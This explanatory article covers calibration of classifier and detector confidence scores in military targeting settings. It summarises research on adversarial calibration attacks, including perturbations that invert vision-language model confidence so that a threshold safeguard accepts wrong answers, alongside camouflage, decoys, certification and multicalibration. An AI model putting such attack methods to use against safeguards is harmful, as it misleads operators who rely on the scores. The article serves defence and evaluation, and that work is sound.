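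None of these experiments used the largest commercial models, which may cope better, and the results from the two small vision-language models that stayed confident in the dark don't settle whether larger ones would. But a model's size and its good record in ordinary conditions are poor substitutes for testing it in the conditions where it will be used. When Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again at the third cloud level, the rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Choosing the encoder with the best-calibrated scores on clean images was therefore little better than choosing one at random for use under cloud.

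## Can an opponent change the score on purpose?

Cloud, noise and new viewing angles distort confidence scores. An opponent can also distort them deliberately, sometimes without changing the label the model gives.

### Same label, different score

Very different logits can lead to the same label. The vehicle in the first section had logits of 4.1, 1.2, 0.4 and −1.0, which gave "tank, 92%". If a change to the image lowers the first logit to 1.3 and leaves the others unchanged, the screen shows "tank, 41%". If the change instead raises the first logit to 8, the screen shows "tank, 99.8%".

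An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, sometimes too small to see, that someone has designed to mislead a model. Most research concerns perturbations that change the label. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) compares two perturbations of the same size on a photograph of a Samoyed dog. One made a ResNet-50 name the wrong breed with 76% confidence, while the other left the label correct but cut its confidence to 2.3%.

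An accuracy test cannot reveal the second kind of attack, because the attack doesn't change any labels. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers would retrain or withdraw a model if its accuracy fell, but will probably keep using it while accuracy stays high.

An opponent who raises the score of a wrong output gives the operator false assurance. With the 90% threshold from the first section, a truck labelled "tank, 60%" would not lead to a strike, but one labelled "tank, 97%" could.

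An opponent can waste the operator's time by lowering the scores of correct outputs. Suppose a crew receives 200 outputs an hour and checks the 20 that score below 90%. If an attack pushes another 100 below 90%, the crew must check 120 instead of 20. It may then act too late, or stop paying attention to the score. Dang and colleagues describe the same problem in fraud detection, where cutting a fraudster's score from 99% to 60% adds manual reviews and delays the response.

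### The 2024 experiments

Galil and El-Yaniv showed in 2021 that an attacker could corrupt an image classifier's confidence without changing its labels. Two studies in 2024 measured how such attacks affect calibration.

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested four attacks on a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, using three image collections, including CIFAR-100 and photographs of German traffic signs. One attack lowered every score, one raised every score, and one set the scores at random. The fourth raised the scores of wrong outputs and lowered those of correct ones, and it did the most damage in nearly every test. In the main tests, the attacker could submit images and read the scores but could not see inside the model. The table gives the ECE in points.

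| Images (network) | Accuracy | No attack | All scores lowered | All scores raised | Wrong raised, correct lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-50) | 88.1% | 5.2 | 54.0 | 12.4 | 60.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (Vision Transformer) | 93.5% | 6.4 | 57.2 | 4.3 | 61.6 |
| Traffic signs (ResNet-50) | 97.2% | 1.9 | 39.6 | 2.9 | 41.9 |
| Traffic signs (Vision Transformer) | 94.7% | 4.0 | 45.9 | 2.9 | 51.9 |

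Raising every score is more harmful than it looks in this table. If every score is 100%, the ECE equals the error rate, which is small for an accurate model. The attacked ResNet's average score on CIFAR-100 was 99.6%, although about 12% of its labels were wrong. An operator who reviewed only outputs scored below 90% would have caught very few of those errors.

Obadinma and colleagues also derive the worst possible result. If a model with K classes has accuracy q, the attacker can at most raise every wrong output to 100% and lower every correct one to 1/K, so

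$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\max} = (1-q)\cdot 1 + q\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right) = 1-\frac{q}{K}$$

For a vehicle classifier with four classes and 90% accuracy, this is 77.5 points.

They then tested defences against the fourth attack. Temperature scaling did almost nothing.

| Defence (ResNet-50) | ECE under attack, CIFAR-100 | ECE under attack, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 41.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 64.3 | 39.6 |
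| Training on perturbed images | 43.1 | 16.0 |
| Adjusting scores to mislead the attacker's search | 22.5 | 7.1 |
| Compression scaling | 21.8 | 9.7 |

Training on perturbed images also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 79%. Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed, moves low scores into a narrower, higher range. It works on average because these models are usually right, so most low scores under attack belong to correct labels. But it would also raise a score that was low for a good reason, such as fog.

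*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar weakness on ImageNet. Changing each pixel value by at most 2 of its 255 brightness steps raised a ResNet-50's calibration error from 3.7 to 47.2 points without changing its accuracy. A network trained on perturbed images had a higher error before the attack, 9.0 points, but the worst attack of that size raised it only to 13.5.

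Emde and colleagues add that an opponent may want the owner to notice the miscalibration. If the owner monitors calibration and withdraws a model when its calibration deteriorates, an attack on the scores can put the whole system out of use.

### What a certificate guarantees

A defence that stops one attack may fail against another. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that methods for detecting altered inputs often seem to work until the attacker knows which method is in use. Certification instead gives a mathematical limit on the damage from any change up to a stated size.

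Emde and colleagues start with randomised smoothing, in which the software adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and combines the results. A small change to the image can shift the combined result only so far. For each image, it is therefore possible to calculate a distance R within which the label cannot change, as well as the lowest score l and the highest score u that a change of that size could produce. The worst possible Brier score over N outputs is then

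$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-l_n)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_n^2\Bigr]$$

Suppose an output scores 92% and its limits are 80% and 97%. If the label is correct, the formula uses 80%, and the squared error rises from 0.006 to 0.040. If the label is wrong, the formula uses 97%, and the squared error rises from 0.85 to 0.94.

The ECE is harder to limit because outputs can move from one bin to another. Emde and colleagues use a computer to search for the worst arrangement, but the search may miss it, so their ECE figures are approximate. The table gives their best results on CIFAR-10, from models with nearly the highest certified accuracy at each size.

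| Size of change, R | Labels certified as correct | Worst ECE found (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 41 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 47 |

These changes are tiny. R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, where each value is on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an R of 0.05 allows a change of about a quarter of a brightness step to each one, and an R of 0.5 allows about 2.3 steps. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels that changes every value by half its range has an R of about 3.5, so these certificates do not cover even a small sticker. They also cover only outputs whose labels could be certified at the given R.

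Smoothing is also slow. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image. A network that takes 30 milliseconds per copy would need 50 minutes for one video frame if it processed the copies one at a time.

*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) does not use the noisy copies. For each confidence bin, it adds the gap measured on unaltered images, a margin for chance, and an estimate of how far a change of size 0.1 could move the score. That estimate is only approximate because it is based on how steeply the score changes at each image, so the resulting limit is not a strict guarantee either.

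The limit held in 90% to 99% of bins for vision transformers on eight medical image collections. It held in only 23% to 57% of bins for a small ResNet on three collections whose training and test images differ. The limits were also loose, differing from the actual error by an average of 32 to 45 points for the smallest vision transformer, even on the first eight collections. A limit that loose would not help an operator decide whether "tank, 92%" is above a 90% threshold.

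### Attacks that reverse the ranking

Attacks can damage discrimination as well as calibration. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four vision-language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers changed each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 steps and required the written answer to stay identical. They measured internal confidence in seven ways, including from token probabilities.

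On unaltered images, the median AUROC of the seven measures was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the set of questions. When an attacker who knew which answers were correct altered the images, the median was 0.09 or lower in all twelve combinations of model and question set, so wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than correct ones. An attacker who didn't know, and assumed that confident answers were correct, still lowered the AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two measures tested that way.

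Khanmohammadi and colleagues then simulated a safeguard that accepts only answers above a confidence threshold. In the worst case, the attack made the safeguard accept 85% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one test where half of all answers were correct, the attack cut accuracy among accepted answers from 74% to 18%, so accepting every answer would have been more accurate.

Their defences also had limited success. For one model, the most robust confidence measure they trained had an AUROC of 0.39 under attack, compared with 0.06 for the least robust one. But its AUROC on unaltered images was only 0.63, compared with 0.87. They also used a second model to check the answers. Its average AUROC was 0.66 on unaltered images, 0.57 when the attacker had no access to it, and 0.29 when the attacker had full access.

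Attacks can also affect the confidence a language model states in words. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that altered questions lowered stated confidence even when the answer stayed the same, though the drop was larger when the answer changed.

### Camouflage, decoys and jamming

All the image attacks above assume that someone can alter the image after the camera takes it. An opponent in the field would usually have to change the scene instead. A printed pattern must survive printing, lighting and the camera's limited resolution before it can affect the model (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*).

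The physical evidence is mixed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) cites earlier tests on real cars seen from about 40 and 60 metres up. With a printed pattern on the roof, an older detector's average confidence that a vehicle was present was between 20% and 75% of its value without the pattern. The pattern's designers had full access to the detector. Simply covering the roof may also explain part of the drop, because in digital tests even a random pattern cut the score by 29%, compared with 73% for a designed one.

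Shrestha and colleagues photographed two model vehicles with and without a printed decal and found that the decal had almost no effect. In the 21 pairs of photographs taken at the intended range, it never made the detector miss the vehicle. It lowered the average confidence score by 2.4 points, and one of the seven poses accounted for nearly all of that drop. But 21 pairs are too few to rule out the decal hiding the vehicle up to 13% of the time, and the test did not include flying a camera over a full-sized vehicle.

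*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that every camouflaged vehicle scored below the detection threshold in a laboratory test with projected images and 3D-printed scenes. This is weaker evidence than a trial with painted vehicles outdoors would be.

Hiding an object from a detector seems easier than making the detector give it a harmless label. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested a printable hull pattern meant to disguise a hostile uncrewed boat. When designed with full access to the detectors, the pattern made them miss the boat in 18% to 23% of the images where they had previously found it, but no version produced a harmless label. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points.

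An opponent with no access to the model can use decoys to get high scores for a wrong label. Suppose that 92 of 100 outputs reading "tank, 92%" really are tanks. If the opponent sets out one decoy for each of those tanks, and each decoy gets the same output, only 92 of 192 such outputs will be tanks, or 48%.

Jamming adds false or noisy signals to a sensor's data. Zhou and colleagues list it alongside adversarial perturbations as interference that radar target recognition must withstand. One radar classifier gave random noise higher scores than known vehicles, which suggests that jamming may not lower confidence, but that experiment did not simulate a jammer.

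### How much access does an opponent need?

Much of the evidence supports one objection to this research, that opponents rarely have access to the model and ordinary changes in conditions are therefore the greater risk. Khanmohammadi and colleagues needed full access to the model and a separate calculation for each image, and their altered images did not work on other models. Obadinma and colleagues tested a ResNet on images designed to attack a Vision Transformer, and the ResNet's ECE rose from 5 points to between 10 and 20, much less than in a direct attack. When the hull pattern was tested on a detector that its designers had not used, the detector missed the boat in only 5% to 8% of images.

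Ordinary conditions can do comparable damage, as simulated cloud did in the satellite and aerial tests. Cloud is therefore a more pressing problem than invisible pixel changes for a drone crew with a secure video link.

But the objection is weaker against two kinds of opponent. The first has captured or bought a copy of the system, or knows that it uses a publicly available model. Seeing the scores can be enough to plan an attack, since the attacks by Obadinma and colleagues on the traffic-sign networks typically needed only about 100 trial images per target. The second opponent has no access to the system but can change the conditions it operates in, for example with decoys, smoke or a new camouflage pattern. This deliberate distribution shift will probably occur when an error would do the operator the most harm.

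An opponent can also attack selectively. If they alter the scores of only one output in 100, the ECE changes by at most 2 points, even if those outputs are the only ones that matter to the crew.

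## Can scores be right on average and wrong in particular sensing conditions?

Scores can also be right on average and badly wrong in some conditions when nobody is attacking the system. Suppose a detector gives a score of 80% to 900 detections in daytime images and 100 in night images. In daylight, 765 of the 900 are right (85%), and at night 35 of the 100 are (35%). In total, 800 of the 1,000 detections are right, which matches the 80% score, so the ECE is zero. But the score is 45 points too high at night and 5 points too low in daylight.

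If acting on a wrong detection is as harmful as ignoring a right one, the operator should act whenever more than 50% of such detections are correct. An operator shown a score of 80% will therefore act at night too, when about two out of three detections with that score are wrong. If the unit later makes half its detections at night, accuracy at this score falls to 60%, even though the detector performs as before in each condition.

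No correction that uses only the score can fix this, because all 1,000 detections start with the same 80%. A correction that also uses the time of day can give 85% to the daytime detections and 35% to the night ones. Adding the time of day also improves discrimination, raising the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.64, and lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.138.

### Box size and position

Real detectors have this problem, which researchers call conditional miscalibration. In 2020, Küppers and colleagues measured how three detectors' calibration varied with the size and position of the bounding box. They used COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. They fitted corrections on 70% of its validation images and tested them on the rest. The table gives the calibration error in points over bins of score, box width and box height, with the best correction of each type.

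| Detector | Uncorrected | Correction using the score | Correction using score and box size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 11.4 | 10.7 | 4.7 |
| R-FCN | 10.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 18.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The ordinary correction hardly helped SSD, whose error was still 10.7 points when the scores were also binned by box size. When Küppers and colleagues binned the same corrected scores by score alone, the error was only 1.3 points, so a tester who ignored box size would have missed the problem. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because narrower bins add chance errors. But Faster R-CNN's error was 5.2 points with the same narrow bins, so chance probably explains less than half of SSD's 10.7.

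Position in the image mattered less. Before correction, R-FCN's error grew towards the edges, where a pedestrian stepping into the road first appears. But adding position to the correction lowered the error by at most 0.6 points for each of the three detectors.

Box size is also a rough guide to range, because a vehicle twice as far away looks half as wide. Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021), in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, showed that differences in calibration between box sizes also damage the ranking of detections. They proved that expected average precision is highest when detections that are more likely to be right always have higher scores. If large boxes scored 60% are right more often than small boxes scored 65%, the small boxes are wrongly ranked above the large ones.

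The researchers first tried to correct the bias by splitting the CenterNet detector's results for each object class into three size groups and applying histogram binning with seven bins to each group. Mean average precision fell from 40.1 to 35.7, because binning gave many different scores the same value and some bins held very few detections. A smoother version, with equal numbers of detections per bin, raised it to 40.4. Across nine detectors, the smoother version's effect ranged from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.6. Larger models gained little, and neither of the two-stage detectors, which first propose regions and then classify them, gained at all. The bias may therefore matter most for the small models that fit on a drone.

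### Weather and light

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime road images and tested them in four other conditions. The table gives the ECE in points for three of them.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
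| DETR | 43.8 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 57.9 |

Faster R-CNN and DETR were badly calibrated in clear weather and worse in other conditions. YOLO11m appears slightly better calibrated at night than by day, even though its mean average precision was 54% lower at night.

An ECE computed over all boxes can be low even when the scores an operator sees are wrong. Suppose a detector produces 9,500 boxes scored 1%, of which 1% are right, and 500 boxes scored 80%, of which half are right. The ECE is 1.5 percentage points, but an operator whose screen shows only the second group sees scores that are 30 points too high. A similar mix could explain YOLO11m's low figures.

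Accuracy can also differ between classes within one condition. The night images contained 2,000 cars but only 22 trucks. YOLO11m found five of those trucks, and only 13% of the boxes it labelled "truck" were right, compared with 67% in clear weather. Errors on so few trucks barely affect a night-time average. The bad-weather images also came from a different collection than the clear ones, so weather was not the only difference between them.

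### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stricter requirement, called multicalibration, out of concern for fairness. A lender could give every member of a poor community the same low score, which would be calibrated for the community as a whole but would harm the members who are likely to repay.

The developer lists a collection of groups, which may overlap, and sets a tolerance α. For every group S in the collection 𝒞 and every score v, the scores must satisfy

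$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{P}(\text{correct}\mid S,\ \text{score}=v)-v\,\bigr|\le\alpha$$

with an exception for a small share of cases that have rare scores.

To achieve this, the method repeatedly finds a group and a score range where the gap exceeds α and moves those scores to the observed accuracy, until no such gap remains. Each step can correct any gap above α, but the example below always corrects the largest. The example divides the 1,000 detections by distance as well as light.

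| | Near | Far | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 540 of 600 right (90%) | 225 of 300 (75%) | 765 of 900 (85%) |
| Night | 20 of 40 (50%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| Both | 560 of 640 (88%) | 240 of 360 (67%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

The developer lists four groups (day, night, near and far) and tolerates gaps of up to 5 points. Night has the largest gap, so the loop lowers all night scores from 80% to 35%. Among detections now scored 35%, the near ones are right 50% of the time, so the loop raises them to 50%, and it lowers the far ones to 25%. It then raises the near daytime detections from 80% to 90%. The 300 far daytime detections still scored 80% are right 75% of the time, which is within 5 points, so the loop stops. Each of the four combinations of light and distance now has its own score, although the developer never listed the combinations.

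Each correction lowers the Brier score by the affected share of detections times the square of the gap. The first correction lowers it by 0.1 × 0.45², from 0.160 to 0.140. Since the Brier score cannot fall below zero, the loop must end. To adjust scores for new images, *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) stores the corrections as a list and applies them in order, so a new far detection at night would go from 80% to 35% and then to 25%.

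### The cost in data, and the groups nobody listed

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the loop needs a number of labelled cases that grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal C|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

where |𝒞| is the number of groups and γ is the smallest group's share of all cases. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 only triples this figure if γ stays the same. Halving the smallest share multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. Later work has reduced the last of these costs. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a proof that, for a finite list of groups, halving the permitted error takes roughly eight times as many cases, and that no method can do much better.

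Adding conditions makes the groups smaller. Five kinds of weather, day and night, three ranges and two sensors give 60 combinations, and each needs its own checked cases.

The number of classes can matter even more. If the scores for all classes have to be calibrated together, each combination of scores is a separate case to check. With scores rounded to the nearest tenth, four classes have 286 possible combinations that add up to one, and ten classes have 92,378. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Low-Degree Multicalibration* that full multicalibration is practically infeasible with more than a few classes. They propose a weaker version that checks averages over each group, including averages weighted by the score, instead of checking every score range separately. The amount of data it needs grows much more slowly with the number of classes, and it still limits overconfidence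 within groups. A display that shows only the top score avoids most of the problem, because that score concerns only whether the label is right.

Calibration is not guaranteed for a group missing from the collection, however much data is available. If "dust on the lens" is not listed, for example, the scores can satisfy the definition and still be far too high whenever the lens is dusty. Calibration for every possible group would require a perfect predictor, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require it only for groups that a program of limited complexity can identify from the available data.

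### Finding the groups automatically

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, now used at Meta, that does not need a list of groups. The developer supplies features, such as age and income, and the method trains a series of small decision trees on those features and the current score. Each tree splits the cases into regions and corrects the remaining errors in each region. Because the corrections change the scores, MCGrad repeats the process with the new scores as input. It stops when the log loss on held-out cases no longer improves, so it may make no correction at all.

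Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 tables of data about people, each with between 11,000 and 3.2 million cases, using a simple model for the original predictions. MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by 56% on average. Isotonic regression reduced it by 10%, and the loop by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, which used a short list of groups, reduced it by 1%. On those groups alone, the loop reduced the error by 36% and MCGrad by 54%. MCGrad's reductions ranged from 3% on the smallest table to 93% on one of the two largest. Part of that difference comes from the measure, which reflects the strength of the statistical evidence of miscalibration and so tends to be higher for large tables.

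At Meta, MCGrad beat Platt scaling in live tests on 24 of 27 models. In a separate comparison of 120 models, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) for 86%, but for the worst-affected tenth the ECE rose by about 8% or more. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and traced most of the failures to mistakes in setting up the data, such as drawing training and test cases from clearly different populations. Meta can fix that mistake, but a drone crew in a new theatre will normally be working in conditions that differ from the training data.

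None of these tests used images. To apply MCGrad to a detector, a developer would have to supply features such as brightness, altitude, box size and sensor type. MCGrad could then find only groups that those features define.

### Does ordinary training already do this?

A large enough network might not need a separate correction. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that correcting a miscalibrated group lowers the loss. If a small network can recognise the group, a slightly larger version of the main network can include the correction. A network with the lowest loss possible for its size should therefore have few such errors left, unless a little extra capacity would still lower the loss substantially.

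Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for groups a network of k units can recognise, the error is at most √α at all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes. With k = 100 and α = 0.01, the error is at most 0.1, with at most 10,200 exceptions. But their measure multiplies each gap by the group's share of all cases, so the night error in the example counts as only 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, which is within the 0.1 limit. The theorem also assumes that training finds nearly the lowest possible loss, and they warn that it does not cover the methods developers use in practice.

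Gilg and colleagues found less size bias in larger detectors, which fits this theory. But the theory concerns the population the training data came from. If all the training images show clear days, a network can reach the lowest possible loss without learning anything about night.

### Three ways to correct the scores

A developer can fit **a separate correction for each condition**. This works well when there are only a few distinct conditions, such as two types of sensor, and each has plenty of checked cases. Taylor and colleagues showed the benefit with thresholds. When they set a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the detector missed about 19% of objects in every kind, within their 20% limit, while a single threshold for all weather missed 25% in fog. But the software must know which condition applies, and the methods they tried for recognising weather from camera images could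 not isolate fog. Time of day, altitude and sensor type are safer choices because the system can record them directly.

**One correction that takes the condition as an input** needs less data. Platt scaling, for example, can have an extra constant for night:

$$\hat q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b+c\,n)}}$$

Here z is the logit of the score, and n is 1 at night and 0 by day. With a = 1, b = 0.35 and c = −2.35, a score of 80% becomes 85% by day and 35% at night. Both conditions share a and b, so the night images are needed only to estimate c, but this assumes that night shifts the logit by the same amount at every score. Replacing n with measured brightness would avoid a sudden jump in the scores at dusk. Küppers and colleagues recommend formulas of this kind over histogram binning when there are several inputs and little data. With score, width and height as inputs, the simplest formula has four constants,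 while binning with five bins per input has 125.

Taylor and colleagues propose a more flexible version that needs no weather label. It uses decision trees to estimate the chance that a box is real from 68 features, including the box's size, its overlap with other boxes and the scores of rival classes. They fit it on about 22,000 labelled daytime and night-time road images. It will work in fog only if fog changes those features in a way the trees have learned.

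Any such formula also returns a number for conditions far outside the test data. In those conditions, it is better to **withhold the score**. The screen can still show the box and the label, with "not tested in fog" in place of a percentage. The operator loses some information, but an 80% that nobody has checked in fog could be as wrong as the 80% at night. For conditions with only a few tests, *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* describes corrections that come with an estimate of their own uncertainty. A developer could withhold the score whenever that uncertainty is too large.

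The three approaches can work together: separate corrections for each sensor, light and range as inputs, and no score in conditions without tests.

### What a test report should tabulate

A report that gives only one ECE for each detector cannot reveal any of these errors. For every condition and score range, it should give the number of independent cases, the average confidence, the accuracy and the margin of error. For the example, the rows for scores of about 80% would look like this:

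| Condition | Cases | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, near | 600 | 80% | 90% ± 2 | −10 |
| Day, far | 300 | 80% | 75% ± 5 | +5 |
| Night, near | 40 | 80% | 50% ± 15 | +30 |
| Night, far | 60 | 80% | 25% ± 11 | +55 |
| Fog | 0 | – | not tested | – |

The report should keep the fog row, because a reader who sees only the tested conditions may assume the list is complete. It should also keep separate rows for combinations such as "night, far". A table with one row for night and another for far objects would show gaps of 45 and 13 points, but not the 55-point gap for far objects at night.

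For a detector, the report also has to state the display threshold, the rule for counting a box as correct, and the share of objects missed in each condition. Important classes need their own rows, since a night-time figure based mostly on cars gives little information about trucks. Prediction sets, which list several possible answers, need the same breakdown, because the rate at which they include the right answer is also an average.

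Many rows will have too few cases at first. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tests whether cheaper but less informative labels can make up for some of the shortage. A supplier should publish even small counts, so that a buyer can add cases from its own trials and see which conditions still need testing.

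## How can a fielded model be recalibrated when the truth is scarce or late?

Testers know which vehicles are on the range, but a crew in the field may never learn whether "tank, 92%" was right. The vehicle drives off, damage assessment takes days, and nobody checks the outputs that looked uninteresting. Missed objects are the least likely to be confirmed because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, a miss leaves no trace while the system is running. In their tests, they set a threshold on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects, but at night it missed 28% to 36%. They could see this only because they had labels for the night images.

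### Selective checking

A biased selection of confirmed cases is a bigger problem than a small number of them. Suppose a model gives 1,000 alerts a score of 90%, but only 700 are right, so the score is 20 points too high. Reviewers pass on 80% of the right alerts and 30% of the wrong ones, and only the alerts they pass on have their outcomes confirmed. That leaves 560 right alerts and 90 wrong ones, so about 86% of the confirmed alerts are right and the score appears only 4 points too high.

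| Alerts | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Passed on | 560 | 90 | 86% |
| Not passed on | 140 | 210 | 40% |

In a log of the 650 alerts passed on, 86% are right, so the model looks overconfident by only 4 points. A developer who recalibrates on that log will lower the score from 90% to 86%, and a log ten times as long would lead to the same correction. More accurate reviewers would distort the log further. If they passed on 95% of the right alerts and 10% of the wrong ones, 96% of the logged alerts would be right and the model would look underconfident.

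The remedy is to choose the cases by lot. A random 100 of the 1,000 alerts, drawn before any reviewer sees them, would show an accuracy of about 70% with a margin of 9 points, which is enough to expose the error. A unit that wants to keep confirming everything its reviewers pass on can add a random tenth of the rest. Of those 35 alerts, about 14 would be right. Each stands for ten, so the estimate is 560 + 140 = 700 right alerts out of 1,000, with a margin of about 5 points. In general, if case i had a probability rᵢ of being checked, and yᵢ is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, the estimated accuracy is

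$$\frac{\sum_i y_i/r_i}{\sum_i 1/r_i}$$

where the sums cover the checked cases. This works only if every case had some chance of a check and someone knows what that chance was. A reviewer's hunch has no known probability. A vehicle drawn by lot may also be gone before a patrol arrives, and the vehicles that leave may differ from those that stay. The log should therefore keep a count of unresolved cases. If 56 of 80 confirmed alerts are right and another 20 remain unresolved, the accuracy in the sample could be anywhere from 56% to 76%.

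### Recalibrating on a few labels

With only 50 randomly chosen labels, a developer should fit as few constants as possible. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) notes that Platt scaling, which has two constants, works well with few labels. Temperature scaling needs only one. If 35 of 50 alerts scored at 90% are right, dividing the score's log-odds by a temperature of about 2.6 lowers it to 70%. The margin of error is 13 points either way, so the new score is rough, but the original 90% is well outside that range.

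Temperature scaling assumes that the scores are all off in the same direction, and it cannot correct for a change in class frequencies. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a serious heart complication of Kawasaki disease occurred in 2.4% of the children in one group and 9.7% in another, and the researchers corrected their model by changing only the constant that shifts the predictions. Platt scaling is safer when both kinds of error may be present. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* applied a fall-risk model to a new group of patients, who had 60% more falls than predicted. A two-constant correction removed the gap and left the AUROC at 0.777.

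The timing of the labelled cases also matters. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) tested the common advice to recalibrate on the freshest data, using click records for 40 million online advertisements. Liu fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to data from the hours just before each test day, for three models and two training periods, repeating each run with three random seeds. The table covers only the test days shared by all fitting periods.

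| Hours of data used for fitting | Corrections that made calibration worse (of 36) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15–18 |
| 3 | 16–20 |
| 6 | 13–17 |
| 12 | 3–5 |
| 24 | 9–11 |

The correction was usually fitted on an evening's data and then applied to a whole day. In the worst case, the model's predictions were too low that evening and too high the next day, so the correction raised predictions that were already too high, and the ECE rose from 0.5 to 1.1 points. Small samples were not the main problem, since six hours of data held at least 620,000 advertisements.

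Liu then took a random 5% of the 12-hour data, about as many advertisements as in a single hour. This sample kept 88% of the improvement that the full 12 hours gave over one hour. A drone crew would probably learn more from 50 vehicles confirmed at different times of day than from 500 confirmed on one evening. But the evidence comes from ten days of advertising in 2014, and Liu could not explain why 24 hours did worse than 12.

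### Correcting the scores without labels

If only the class frequencies have changed, a developer can estimate the new ones from the model's own outputs. Suppose that half the objects in a test were targets, and that the model flagged 90% of the targets and 10% of the other objects. It gave every flagged object a score of 90%, which was calibrated. On a new road it flags 18% of objects. If π is the share of targets there, then

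$$0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi) = 0.18$$

and π is 10%. Out of 100 objects, the model flags nine targets and nine others, so the score should be 50%.

The calculation again assumes that each class looks the way it did in the test. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats changed frequencies as only one possible cause of miscalibration and uses observed outcomes to test whether they explain it. Decoys would break the assumption in the most harmful way, because the extra flags would look like extra targets and the correction would raise the scores just as the true accuracy fell.

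Another possible explanation for the 18% is that the views the model flags are less common on the road, while nine out of ten flagged objects are still targets. In that case the score of 90% is still right, and about 24% of the objects on the road are targets. The images alone are not enough to tell which explanation is true.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that this problem is general. Even with complete knowledge of the old labelled data and unlimited new images, no one can work out a model's new accuracy without assuming something about what changed, because the relation between images and correct labels can change while the images look the same. Every method that uses no new labels therefore depends on an assumption and fails when that assumption is false. A few new labels can distinguish the two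 explanations. If someone checked 20 randomly chosen flagged objects, about 10 would be targets under the first explanation and about 18 under the second.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimate, average thresholded confidence. The developer sets a threshold so that the share of held-out outputs scoring below it equals the model's error rate on that data. If the model is wrong on 10% of held-out images, the threshold is the score that 10% of those images fall below, say 62%. In the field, the share of outputs scoring below 62% is the estimated error rate. If that share rises to 25%, the estimated accuracy is 75%, and the developer could then choose a temperature that lowers the average score to 75%.

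This works only if the scores fall when accuracy does. In Ferdous's test, internal confidence hardly fell on very dark images, so an estimate based on it would probably have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

In their own tests, Garg and colleagues' estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a new method against nine existing ones on 18 sets of shifted images. The new method compares the model's outputs with those of a second, broadly trained model such as CLIP. With CLIP, its estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, versus about 8.5 for average thresholded confidence and 14.9 for the worst method.

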